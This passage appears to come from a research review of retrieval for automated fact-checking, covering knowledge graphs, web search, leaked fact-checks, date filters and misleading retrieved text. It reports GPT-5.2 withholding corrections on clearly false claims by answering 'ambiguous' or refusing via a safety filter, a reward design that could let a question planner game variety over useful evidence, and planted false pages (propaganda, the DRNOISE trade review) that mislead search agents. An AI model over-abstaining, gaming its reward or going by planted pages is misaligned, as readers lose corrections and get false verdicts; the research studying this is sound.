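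The gains on the other two datasets are uncertain because the full system scores 72.8% on HOVER and 81.3% on LIAR-New in the main results, well above the figures in this comparison.

### Training a model to question the graph

A program may fail to find the right fact even when the graph contains it, especially if it searches with the claim's own wording. *DeLIVeR* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model, the planner, to write better questions. The planner writes at least four for each claim, which should cover different aspects such as who, when and where. The program compares each question's embedding with those of the entities and links in the graph and takes the closest match. A second model, which the training doesn't change, reads these matches and gives the verdict.

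During training, the planner writes eight sets of questions for the same claim, and each set receives a reward:

reward = 0.15 × format + 0.60 × variety + 0.25 × accuracy

Format is 1 if the output follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. Variety is the share of the desired question types that the set covers. Accuracy is 1 if a model judges the retrieved information to be correct and 0 otherwise. Training then raises the probability of sets that scored above the average of the eight and lowers the probability of sets that scored below it.

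These weights strongly favour variety. A well-formatted set that covers every question type but retrieves bad evidence scores 0.75, while a set that covers half the types and retrieves good evidence scores 0.70. The planner can therefore learn to produce the first kind of set, although the second is more useful to a fact-checker.

With a 7-billion-parameter planner, DeLIVeR reached the following F1 scores out of 100. HippoRAG2, an existing graph method, was its strongest competitor in the study.

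| Method | LIAR | FEVER | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 38.69 | 39.90 | about 38 |
| Plain passages, one search | 58.85 | 60.98 | 58.61 |
| HippoRAG2 | 72.93 | 75.16 | 69.97 |
| DeLIVeR | 83.73 | 84.57 | 79.70 |

A lead of about ten points on three datasets is large, but the baselines are weak. Half of the FEVER claims were true and half were false, so random guessing would get about 50% right. The closed-book model got only 39.48% right, though it may have abstained often, which would count as an error here. The team sorted LIAR statements into real and fake, and 72% of all statements count as real. HippoRAG2's accuracy there was 72.29%, about the same as labeling every statement real.

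The graph was also made for the test. GPT-4 built it from each dataset's own evidence, so the system never had to cope with the gaps in Wikidata. Nguyen and colleagues kept the claims and labels out of the graph, but a fact-checker's evidence can still reveal the conclusion. To reduce noise, they also removed entities with fewer than two connections, which in a real system would tend to exclude little-known people and places. In a manual check of 500 extracted facts, 91.8% were correct as a whole.

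The number of questions made little difference. On LIAR, F1 was 81.15 with two questions, 83.73 with four and 82.21 with sixteen. No experiment tested the trained planner on ordinary passages, so the performance may come more from its questions than from the graph.

Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 200 wrong verdicts on PolitiFact claims. The most common problem, in 48% of cases, was that the retrieved evidence didn't match the questions, even though a well-trained planner had produced them. In another 34%, the questions missed an important part of the claim. Irrelevant and redundant questions were less common.

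### Graphs against plain passages

The main argument for graphs is that they connect facts from different documents. In the Acme example, a program can follow the links from Acme to Mira and from Mira to Alder.

This advantage hardly matters for simple questions. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) found that plain passages did best on questions with a one-step answer and graph methods on multi-step ones. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) found much the same on questions about novels. Plain search recovered 83.2% of the evidence for simple questions, and the graph method HippoRAG recovered 87.9% to 90.9% for harder ones.

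What the judge gets to read also matters. Methods such as HippoRAG use the graph as an index and return the original passages. Others return only the extracted facts, and *RAG vs. GraphRAG* reports that these methods generally did worse because the extraction had left out details that the answer needed. For example, reducing a passage to "Mira → founded → Acme" may omit the date, the co-founder or the word "allegedly".

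Graph methods' advantage on multi-step questions looks smaller under a stricter measure. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) counts a search as successful only if it finds every passage in the chain. On three-step questions, most graph methods did this 6–10% of the time, barely more often than plain search. One reached 28%, but it gave the model about 4,100 words per question, nearly five times as many as plain search did. A search that finds two of three passages recovers 67% of the evidence but fails this test. The stricter measure suits the Acme claim, which needs all three of its passages.

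The graph methods failed mainly because they searched once, starting from the entities in the question, and rarely reached entities beyond the first intermediate one. In one case, HippoRAG2 retrieved the fact that the album *Darlings* was by Kevin Drew but found nothing on his band or on Toronto, and it based its answer on a passage about Greyhound in Philadelphia.

Fewer tests have used claims. In *Fact or Fiction?*, a 2024 study of claims checked against a knowledge graph, the best model used one-step lookups and did worst on multi-step claims. Pavlíček and colleagues let their program follow up to two links, which is enough to reach Alder from the Acme claim but not France. In their small stores, graph-assisted search gave the judge the same packets as dense search. On this evidence, a graph is worth trying for claims that join several facts, but there is little reason to prefer one for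 simple claims.

### What these sources leave out

The best argument for encyclopedias and graphs is that people can inspect and control them. A reader can check a one-line fact much faster than a long article, and a developer can choose which sources to include. An editor can also add a fact without retraining the model. Whitehouse and colleagues point out that a system could then spot a false story that contradicts the knowledge base, even before labelled examples of that story exist.

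Encyclopedias are limited by their coverage. *Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas and Uzuner, 2026) compared how accurately five models judged the same claims using evidence from Wikipedia, Google and PubMed, a database of medical abstracts. On LIAR's political claims, accuracy was 21–26% with Wikipedia and 38–42% with Google. Guessing among the six ratings would give about 17%, so Wikipedia helped very little. Part of Google's advantage may come from PolitiFact's own articles on these claims, since the study did not filter results by date. But on biomedical claims, accuracy was also higher with PubMed (57–60%) than with Wikipedia (39–45%), which suggests that a specialised source is better where one exists.

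Combining Google, Wikipedia and PubMed didn't always help. On LIAR, accuracy with all three was about 29–32%, lower than with Google alone. The extra passages may have distracted the models or displaced better evidence.

Testing only on FEVER can make Wikipedia look sufficient for fact checking. *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking* (2021) reports 74% accuracy on FEVER with Wikipedia and 72% with Google. On a set of real-world claims, accuracy was 38% with Wikipedia and 61% with Google.

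Many subjects have no Wikipedia page. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project in which a language model writes encyclopedia articles from memory, found no page for 43% of the subjects it checked. A model chose those subjects, so the share could be higher or lower for claims in circulation. The project also searches 133 approved websites, which cover more subjects without accepting the whole web as a source.

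Coverage also varies by language, although the evidence is thin. In a set of social media posts, *Entity-aware Cross-lingual Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2025) measured the share of entities that a program could confidently link to well-known Wikipedia entries. That share ranged from about a third to just under two thirds, with Dutch and Turkish lowest and Arabic slightly above English. The study did not test whether the linked pages had the evidence to settle a claim. A claim about a Turkish town council, for example, could be linked correctly to the town's page even if that page had no useful evidence.

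Delays also limit what a knowledge base can answer. The evaluation that recorded "Who won Paris" also lists a question about the date of the 2026 Oscars, which the service couldn't answer because nobody had published the date yet. After an event, someone has to update the entry. Until then, a lookup can return the old mayor or the old province, and there may be no sign in the fact itself that it is out of date.

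Rumours are the hardest case. If someone posts that a mayor resigned this morning and her entry doesn't mention it, the story may be false or the entry may be out of date. The judge has no way to distinguish the two, so it should abstain. A lookup can refute a new rumour only when the rumour conflicts with something already on record. For example, a recorded birth year of 1990 refutes the claim that a politician fought in the Vietnam War.

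## How much does web search improve verdicts, and how much of the gain comes from published fact-checks?

A web search can find news that no encyclopedia has recorded yet and, for older claims, a professional fact-check that states the answer. Both help a model reach the right verdict, but a model that mostly repeats published fact-checks may do much worse on a rumour that nobody has checked.

### Fifteen models on PolitiFact claims

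In 2025, DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or abstain. Four of the models could search the web. In a separate test, all 15 received summaries of PolitiFact articles from an archive the team had built.

These are the macro F1 scores for the models with a search version. The archive columns are for six summaries per claim.

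| Model | Closed-book | Web search | Archive | Web search and archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Without outside text, the standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did little better, and the best, OpenAI's o1, reached 0.38.

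GPT-4o scored 0.50 higher with search, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.35 higher (before rounding). Some of the gain may have other causes, because OpenAI's search versions are separate models released months after those without search.

Both Google models did slightly worse with search. DeVerna and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble finding useful pages, since they almost never gave a link. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave one in 14 of its 6,137 answers, and the Thinking version gave none. But a model can use a page without citing it, so the missing links don't prove that the searches failed.

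### What the models cited

GPT-4o Search gave at least one link in 64% of its answers, and in 46% of all answers it linked to the PolitiFact article on the claim it was judging. The figures for GPT-4o mini Search were 63% and 44%. For both models, about 70% of the answers with links cited the article that contained the reference label.

This is good evidence that published verdicts account for much of the gain, but their exact share is unclear because the study doesn't compare accuracy between answers that cited the article and answers that didn't. A model may also have cited PolitiFact on claims it could have judged from other pages.

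After PolitiFact, the most common sources included two other fact-checking sites, FactCheck.org and Snopes, along with Wikipedia, the Associated Press, CNN and US government sites. The team looked up how NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score the reliability of news sites from 0 to 100, rated each source. Nearly 99% of the sources were rated "Generally Credible", according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary by Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center.

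The sources also leaned left. DeVerna and colleagues used a dataset that scores sites from −1 to +1 based on who shared them on Twitter, with negative scores for sites shared more by Democrats and positive scores for those shared more by Republicans. The most common score was about −0.3, which is PolitiFact's score, but the sources still leaned left when they excluded PolitiFact.

This measure describes a site's audience, so a fact-checking site could score −0.3 because its articles are slanted or because Democrats share fact-checks more often. The study didn't test whether the lean affected any verdicts, but the lean could make some readers distrust a system that presents itself as neutral.

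### Copying a verdict from an archive

The archive held 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles, written by GPT-3.5, each ending with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets. For every claim, the program searched the archive using the speaker's name and PolitiFact's wording of the claim. The summary of the article on that exact claim was among the top three results for 96% of claims and among the top six for 98%. The model therefore mostly had to find the matching summary and copy its verdict.

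The summaries raised macro F1 by an average of 233% across 35 comparisons, but percentage gains look large when the starting score is low. Llama 3.2 11B improved the most, by 351%, but only from 0.15 to 0.66, which is less than GPT-4o Search scored without the archive. Adding the archive to GPT-4o Search raised its score by just 21%.

The models sometimes failed to copy the right verdict even when it was in the prompt. With six summaries, GPT-4o was 86% accurate, although its prompt contained the right verdict for 98% of claims. When it gave a rating, it was nearly always correct (its average precision was 0.97), so most of the shortfall probably came from abstaining. Across the archive tests, models abstained on roughly one claim in ten.

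They also often gave a rating when the matching summary was missing and they should have abstained. Summaries were rarely missing in the test, so this hardly affected the scores, but it would matter a lot in practice because a new claim has no matching summary.

DeVerna and colleagues' results support the conclusion that models can match a claim to its fact-check and report the verdict. They draw a broader conclusion, that models are limited mainly by their access to the right information and less by how they reason about it. But they didn't test the models on an archive with the verdicts removed, so the experiment can't show how well the models would have reasoned from the evidence alone.

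Still, the case for curated archives is strong. PolitiFact's articles were freely available online, yet GPT-4o Search did clearly worse with the whole web than plain GPT-4o did with six summaries. An archive is also fast, and its owner decides what goes into it. *From Articles to Premises* notes that similar or reworded claims tend to reappear, so fact-checkers repeat work they have already done. A system that only matched such claims to existing fact-checks would still be valuable.

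Using a fact-check archive would be harder in practice than in this test. People repeat rumours in their own words, which makes the right article harder to find, and a claim about a different year could bring up the wrong verdict. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that a working archive would have to cover many subjects, stay up to date and deal with conflicting evidence. Their test couldn't include conflicts between fact-checkers because PolitiFact supplied both the archive and the reference labels.

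### Newer models on claims from X

*COMMUNITYFACT* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on more recent claims from the social network X. It started from Community Notes, corrections that volunteers write for misleading posts. A note becomes public only after enough people with differing views rate it helpful.

The team took helpful notes from 2025 and had GPT-5.5 turn each post and its note into short claims. A claim from the post counts as false if the note refutes it and true if the note supports or clarifies it. The test used the newest 3,578 claims, which covered politics and finance in five languages.

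Three of the models could search the web. These are their macro F1 scores on a scale of 100:

| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first | Web search | Change when given the note's links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.09 | 54.81 | 75.59 | +1.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.01 | 66.97 | 78.13 | −0.67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.85 | 71.58 | 83.80 | +1.97 |

The best closed-book score, Grok's 71.58, was below the lowest score with search, GPT-5-nano's 75.59. Google's model gained from search this time, so the losses in the earlier study were probably due to the versions tested then.

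The gain from search depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with each model's better closed-book score, search added 10 points for Gemini, 12 for Grok and 21 for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano's gain rises to 37 points when compared with its direct answers, but those were no better than answering "true" every time, which would score about 38.6.

The overall ranking also has exceptions. On the 106 French claims about finance, Grok scored 76.69 without search, higher than GPT-5-nano (59.45) and Gemini (68.18) scored with search. Adding search raised Grok's score by only 0.33 points. The sample is small, but a French user checking financial rumours would have had little reason to prefer GPT-5-nano or Gemini just because they could search.

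The labels limit how high any score can go. When the team independently judged a sample of claims, they agreed with the label on 90.3% of them. Some disagreements arose because GPT-5.5 had stated a claim more sharply than the post did. Others concerned disputed matters, such as the status of Kashmir.

Published corrections probably helped here too. The models searched the web in 2026 for claims from 2025, and by then news outlets and fact-checkers could have covered many of them. Grok cited social media heavily, so it may sometimes have found the original post with the note attached.

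In a further test, Singh and colleagues gave the three models the links cited in each note. The models could search further if a page was unavailable or insufficient. GPT-5-nano and Grok each improved by less than two points. Gemini did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Singh and colleagues think the improvement came from using the sources people had found helpful. In this setting, the overlap between the websites a model cited and those in the notes rose from 0.13 to 0.56 for GPT-5-nano and from 0.62 to 0.94 for Grok. Gemini's overlap stayed near zero. Grok also cited fewer links, 13.9 per claim instead of 21.9.

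The explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it. Gemini scored 78.13 with almost no overlap, so a model can evidently do well with other sources. But many of its links led to Google's own search pages, so the overlap measure may not reflect the sources it actually used.

These links give a model the evidence behind a correction without necessarily giving it the verdict, and they added at most two points. Singh and colleagues don't recommend waiting for them, because most of the checking has been done by the time a helpful note exists. They suggest training a program on past notes to propose likely sources for new claims, but they haven't tested one yet.

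### Blocking published fact-checks

Blocking published fact-checks is a direct way to measure how much a model depends on them. Tian, Yu and colleagues tried this, with models that are now old, in *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (2024). One model wrote search queries and gave the verdict, while another searched the web and summarised the results. They took the claims from PolitiFact and reduced its six ratings to true and false.

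With DuckDuckGo as the search engine, GPT-4's macro F1 rose from 58.9% to 70.3%. With PolitiFact's website blocked, the score was 66.9%, so about 8 of the 11 points gained remained. GPT-3.5 scored 60.3% whether or not PolitiFact was blocked, only one point more than without search. Results varied between runs by margins of 5 to 10 points, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much of the gain came from PolitiFact.

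Search didn't help on every dataset. On FEVER 2.0, whose claims come from Wikipedia, GPT-4 scored about 85% with or without search. Tian and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned most of those facts in training.

Blocking PolitiFact also doesn't remove its conclusions from the web. Other organisations may have checked the same claim, and news articles often repeat what fact-checkers found. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) gives both as reasons why verdicts still turn up after a system excludes the claim's own fact-check.

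Text that reveals a fact-checker's verdict in this way is called leaked evidence. Glockner and colleagues (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, argue that a realistic test needs evidence that is enough to refute the claim and does not come from an existing fact-check. They found that models trained on a large collection of real claims relied on leaked evidence. Such a model could score well in a test but fail on a new rumour that has no published verdict and perhaps no evidence against it yet.

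Leaked evidence is hard to filter out precisely. Glockner and colleagues looked for the web addresses of fact-checking sites and for phrases typical of fact-checks, but their filter sometimes caught material about a different claim. In one case, it paired a rumour that Cadbury chocolate eggs contained HIV-positive blood with one about infected oranges from Libya.

When a new rumour resembles an older one, a fact-check of the older one is fair evidence. A test that removes every page from fact-checking sites therefore excludes material that a real fact-checker would use. It can underestimate a system's performance as a result, although an unfiltered test is likely to overestimate it.

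### Searching only the past

Many tests now also limit search to pages from before the claim, which removes later news coverage as well as the fact-check.

*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) combines the two approaches by removing results from more than 150 fact-checking sites and adding a "before:" date to every query, which limits results to older pages. *VeriTaS* (2026), a test whose makers regularly add new claims, allows up to five searches per claim and keeps only pages from before the claim's date.

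Wang and colleagues also instruct their agent to ignore any later information that gets past its date filter. A model may not reliably disregard something it has just read, so the filter is the more important safeguard.

A claim's label should refer to the same date as the evidence. "Alice is the CEO of Company X" may be true in January and false in June. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) therefore gives the judge a reference date with each claim and bases the label on the evidence for that date.

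Once fact-checks are removed, pages published after a post may improve accuracy only slightly, according to tests of one system that classifies news posts with pictures (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *RAEGNet*). The researchers removed pages that stated or implied a verdict, then compared results using only evidence from before each post with results using all the remaining evidence. Adding the later evidence raised accuracy from 92.8% to 93.1% on a set of Chinese posts, from 91.1% to 91.9% on an English set, and from 83.7% to 84.3% on a mixed set.

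The later pages therefore added less than one point. But this system also learns from thousands of labelled posts, so it can use writing style and pictures as well as evidence. On the Chinese posts, a rival system with no outside evidence reached 90.3%. A system that relies mainly on the evidence it is given might lose more without the later pages.

A date filter can't remove a verdict that the judge learned in training. Claims from after the training cutoff avoid this problem.

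### Before and after the headline

Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LiveFact*, built a test with such claims. They collected 737 world news events from November 2025 and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 4,392 claims about them. About a third of the claims were real, a third fake and a third ambiguous, meaning the available evidence couldn't settle them. The authors reviewed each claim at least three times.

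One event concerned three Chinese astronauts stranded on a space station after debris damaged their return capsule. The real claim described this and the plan to send an empty spacecraft to fetch them. The fake claim was that, according to a leaked bulletin, the astronauts had used over 65% of their emergency oxygen. The ambiguous claim was that China had delayed a docking by 45 minutes to coincide with the evening news on state television.

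The test is a useful contrast to the PolitiFact experiments because o4-mini had just made up the fake claims, so no fact-checker could have published a verdict on them.

The judge receives a short description of the people and organisations involved, along with search results on the event. For copyright reasons, the search results contain only page titles, source names and dates. Xu and colleagues set the cutoff for these results at three days before the headline, the day itself, or three days later.

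They score the answers in two ways. The first compares each answer with the claim's final label. The second asks what a person could have concluded from the evidence at that point, so a claim that later proved real counts as ambiguous if nothing had confirmed it yet. These are some of the accuracy scores, in percent:

| Model | Final label, 3 days before | Final label, headline day | Final label, 3 days after | Label at the time, 3 days before |
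|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 76.3 | 77.3 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.9 | 78.6 | 81.0 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.3 | 79.8 | 82.1 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9 | 69.0 | 69.8 | 23.7 |
| Always answers "ambiguous" | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 84.2 |

Accuracy rose by 24 to 29 points between the first date and the day of the headline, and by at most 2.4 points over the next three days. Fresh news therefore helped the models a lot even though no published verdict existed, and most of the benefit came with the first reports.

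The benefit in practice is probably smaller than this, because o4-mini wrote the claims from the same headlines that the judges later received. A real claim therefore often closely matches one of those headlines, but a rumour on social media wouldn't match the news so closely. The invented claims in this test had also never circulated, whereas a rumour might have spread to other websites, where a search would find copies of it.

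Before the headline, the models differed mainly in how often they abstained. The evidence available then left 84% of claims ambiguous. Llama 3.3 still called most of them real or fake, while GPT-5.2 mostly abstained, as it should have. None of the 18 models in the main comparison was more accurate than always answering "ambiguous", but macro F1 is a fairer measure. GPT-5.2 had a macro F1 of 0.64, while always answering "ambiguous" would score about 0.30.

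GPT-5.2 was sometimes too cautious when it judged claims on the day of the headline. Of the 1,390 claims that Xu and colleagues considered clearly false on that day's evidence, the model called 83.2% fake, three real and 147 (10.6%) ambiguous. It gave no answer for the remaining 83 (6.0%), apparently because a safety filter stopped it from discussing sensitive topics.

Calling a hoax ambiguous is much less harmful than calling it real, but a reader who asks about it still doesn't get the correction. Xu and colleagues see this caution as the main weakness of the most capable models. Their detailed breakdown covers only GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

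Some of these errors are also debatable. One fake claim said that a senior US diplomat had privately demanded that Israel free exactly 200 Palestinian prisoners. GPT-5.2 answered "ambiguous" because the coverage didn't confirm the demand. The reference label was "fake" because the evidence was held to contradict the claim. But a judge given only headlines can hardly rule out a private conversation, and many fact-checkers would probably also have hesitated to call the claim fake.

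The team repeated the test on 4,222 claims from December 2025 with eight open models and got similar results. Qwen3-235B rose from 52.2% three days before the headline to 78.8% on the day and 80.5% three days later.

### Reusing old evidence for new claims

A new claim may have no fact-check of its own, but older fact-checks can still contain facts that help to judge it. For example, a fact-check about last year's unemployment figures could help when a politician makes a different claim about the same figures.

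*From Articles to Premises* describes PrimeFacts, a collection built from 13,106 PolitiFact articles. The team first removed sentences that stated the verdict, then picked out the sentences in which the journalist linked to a listed source, assuming that these contain the main evidence.

Such sentences often make little sense alone. "He took office in 2019," for example, is useless to a search program without the person's name. A language model therefore rewrites the sentence to stand alone, as in "Volodymyr Zelenskyy took office as President of Ukraine in May 2019." In a third version, the model reads the whole article and lists the key facts, whether or not the journalist linked to a source for them.

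The team tested how easily a keyword search could find these facts using the claim as the query. They also gave models the facts from each claim's article and asked for a verdict. These are the results when Llama 3.3 70B did both the rewriting and the judging:

| Evidence | Share of the article's facts in the top 10 results | Macro F1, two labels | Macro F1, five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original linked sentences | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
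| Rewritten sentences | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Facts chosen by the model | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

Rewriting clearly helped, and the facts chosen by the model did even better. This may be partly because those facts tend to repeat words from the claim, which makes them easy to find with a keyword search. They could also hint at the article's conclusion, although two annotators found no leaked verdicts in a sample of 100.

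The experiment's only baseline is a program that always gives the most common label. Llama was not tested without the evidence and may have memorized some of these claims in training, so the results don't show how much the evidence contributed.

These results give a rough idea of how much the verdicts mattered in the archive that DeVerna and colleagues built. Llama 3.2 90B scored 0.84 on six ratings with that archive when the summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, while Llama 3.3 70B scored at most 0.42 here on five ratings with facts from the right article but no verdict. The models and claims differ, and a few isolated facts leave out much of an article's reasoning. But the gap is so large that most of the archive's benefit probably came from the verdicts.

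The test also only simulates reuse. The model judged every claim using facts from that claim's own fact-check, which wouldn't exist yet for a new claim. A real test would give the model only facts from articles published before the claim. Scores would almost certainly be lower, since older articles would often lack the fact needed to settle the claim.

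## When does retrieved text lead the model to a wrong verdict?

When nobody has published a fact-check of a claim, the evidence packet contains whatever else the search found. Some of that text can lead the model to a wrong verdict that it would have avoided without retrieved text.

### What misleading text looks like

In the simplest case, the search returns irrelevant text that shares words with the claim. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a claim about Clinton for which the search returned a post about Harris with the same phrasing. In that example, GPT-4 still gave the right verdict, even when it was given five irrelevant posts.

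Retrieved text on the right subject is harder for a model to ignore, even when it doesn't settle the claim. *CAAFC* gives the example of a claim that Cameron Diaz, as a teenager, bought marijuana from Snoop Dogg, who went to the same high school. The search found that both attended Long Beach Polytechnic High School in the late 1980s. This confirms the shared school but not the purchase, and a judge that overlooks the difference could mark the whole claim as supported.

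Accurate text can mislead the model if it describes the wrong period. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who has won the most Album of the Year awards. Pages from before February 2024 name two studio engineers tied on four wins, which was correct then but is not now. Pages can also be too new. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, a search on a claim about job growth in the 2000s returned accurate figures for 2024, and the judge got the claim wrong.

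Other pages repeat the false story. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, searched Google for the claim that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. The results included articles from the BBC and Iran's Mehr News Agency, which contradicted each other. A model that only counts articles for and against such a claim will get it wrong whenever more of them repeat the story than correct it.

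Finally, someone may publish a false page so that search tools will find it. Audits of commercial chatbots have examined this tactic in the case of state propaganda. The page can look like an ordinary report and contain no hidden instructions, so a filter for them won't catch it.

### Why false stories are exposed

A search ranks pages largely by how well they match the query. In the first hours of a false story, the best matches may be the pages spreading it, because they use the same names and wording as the claim. A page that could refute the story may be worded quite differently. For a false rumour that a mayor resigned this morning, the best evidence against it might be the minutes of a council meeting she chaired in the afternoon, which won't contain the word "resigned".

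For many invented events, no page exists that refutes them. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) includes a machine-written story about an eruption near the town of Worcester. Newspapers don't report that an eruption didn't happen, so until somebody debunks the story, a search can return only the story itself or general pages about Worcester and volcanoes.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, measured a similar imbalance for questions that have no answer, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" Only 13–22% of the documents the models retrieved for these questions contained any sign that there was no answer. When all the useful documents contained such a sign, the models declined to answer 89–99% of the time. When all of them seemed to support an answer, the models declined only 16–20% of the time. The study used questions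 rather than claims, but a judge checking a claim about an invented event faces much the same problem.

A model is more likely to reach a wrong verdict if it reads only the search snippets. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) warns that models with search often answer from snippets alone, so they may repeat a false statement without opening the page it came from.

*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* also measured what search did to the verdicts. Language models wrote news stories, and a model then assessed 697 claims from them, first from memory and then with search results:

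| Outcome | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Could not assess | 315 | 112 |
| Wrong | 33 | 92 |
| Correct | 349 | 493 |

Search produced 144 more correct verdicts and 59 more wrong ones. Among the claims the model assessed, the share it got wrong rose from 9% to 16%. Irrelevant search results accounted for 55 of the 92 errors, so better filtering might have prevented many of them.

The share of true claims that the model judged correctly fell from 87% to 67%, so the extra correct verdicts came from false claims. A reader who would otherwise have had no answer may accept this trade-off, but a moderator who removes posts based on the model's verdicts would remove more true ones.

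Search works much better on false stories that alter a real event. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Manipulated Contents Using Knowledge-Grounded Inference*, collected 2,500 headlines in the summer of 2024 and made 4,270 false versions, either by reversing the meaning or by changing a detail such as a name or number. Their system searched Google and gave extracts to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from that year. These are the accuracy scores, in percent:

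| Headlines | Closed-book | With search |
|---|---|---|
| True | 43.4 | 65.7 |
| False, meaning reversed | 58.8 | 93.9 |
| False, detail changed | 69.4 | 91.0 |

The system assumes that everything it retrieves is true. That is reasonable for altered headlines, because news outlets had covered the real events, so the search could find the correct version and the model only had to detect the difference. It would be a bad assumption for a story found only on the pages of whoever invented it.

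Even with search, the system failed on about a third of the true headlines. It rejected one that called Keir Starmer the British prime minister. The search results also named Starmer, but the model relied on outdated memory and answered that Rishi Sunak held the office. Some other errors may come from the delay between headline and search, since a casualty figure can change within days. Meng and colleagues also counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

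*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports a similar tendency in a system that checks a claim against reliable sources and writes an article only if the claim passes. When the evidence was slightly ambiguous or incomplete, the system also rejected true claims, so a system that rejects more claims isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Political claims and Reddit posts

Zeng and colleagues built a test called RAGuard to measure how misleading pages affect verdicts. It has 2,648 PolitiFact claims by US presidential candidates from 2000 to 2024, about half of them true, and 16,331 Reddit documents. In one example, a true claim about insulin for people on Medicare, the US health programme for older people, comes with a post by someone whose father spends $700 a month on insulin. The post may be honest, but it suggests that the claim is false.

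GPT-4 labelled the posts by judging each claim from one post at a time. Posts that led it to the correct verdict counted as supporting (16.4% of the total), those that led it to the opposite verdict counted as misleading (11.1%), and the rest counted as irrelevant.

Zeng and colleagues then tested five models, none newer than 2024. The prompt warned that the posts might be irrelevant or incorrect. These are the accuracy scores, in percent:

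| Model | Closed-book | One retrieved post | Five retrieved posts | One misleading post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 37.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 30.6 |

Every model did one to six points worse with retrieval. A single retrieved post was misleading for 21.3% of claims, and a set of five included at least one misleading post for 44.8%. Yet three of the five models were slightly more accurate with five posts than with one, perhaps because the larger set also included more supporting posts.

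The misleading posts in the last column are by definition ones that had already misled GPT-4. The column shows that a post that misleads one model will usually mislead others, but it doesn't show how often a model would come across such a post.

In another test, each model received one post from the claim's own set, regardless of the post's label. Four of the five models scored only 51–53%, little better than guessing. Misleading posts make up 11% of the collection, so they can't explain all of Claude's 23-point drop. Irrelevant posts must also have misled the models, unless the models often replied that the post didn't settle the claim, since the scoring counted any answer other than true or false as an error.

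RAGuard is a harsh test of retrieval because its claims were well known and its only source was Reddit. When DeVerna and colleagues let GPT-4o search the whole web for PolitiFact claims, macro F1 rose by 0.50, but the model could find PolitiFact's own articles. The two results are consistent if the effect of retrieval depends mostly on which sources the search can reach.

### One false report against many true records

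Newer models also fail when a false page states an answer outright and the true answer takes work to find. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests search agents on 100 questions about invented business records. In one question, the agent must identify the supplier that had a valid safety certificate at the end of March 2024 and made all three of its deliveries on time that month. No document states that the answer is Brindle Components, so the agent has to combine a vendor directory with certification dates and delivery records. A second set of records, from accounts and gate logs, leads to the same supplier.

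The test then adds one false document to the collection, a short trade-press review that names a different supplier, Orison Fabrication. All the true records stay in the collection. The table gives average accuracy over three runs, in percent. The last column covers only the questions that a model had answered correctly without the false review.

| Model | Without the false report | With the false report | Switched to the false answer |
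|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

A single document lowered the scores of the four stronger models by 66 to 88 points. The score of MiroFlow, a different agent program that also ran on GPT-5.4, fell from 70% to 22%, so the problem isn't specific to one agent design.

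In one GPT-5.4 run, the agent found both the false report and at least one true record for every question. But it averaged 4.5 searches, down from 7.1, and collected a complete set of records for only 16 questions, down from 45. In a few cases, it gave the false answer even though it had already retrieved records that refuted the report.

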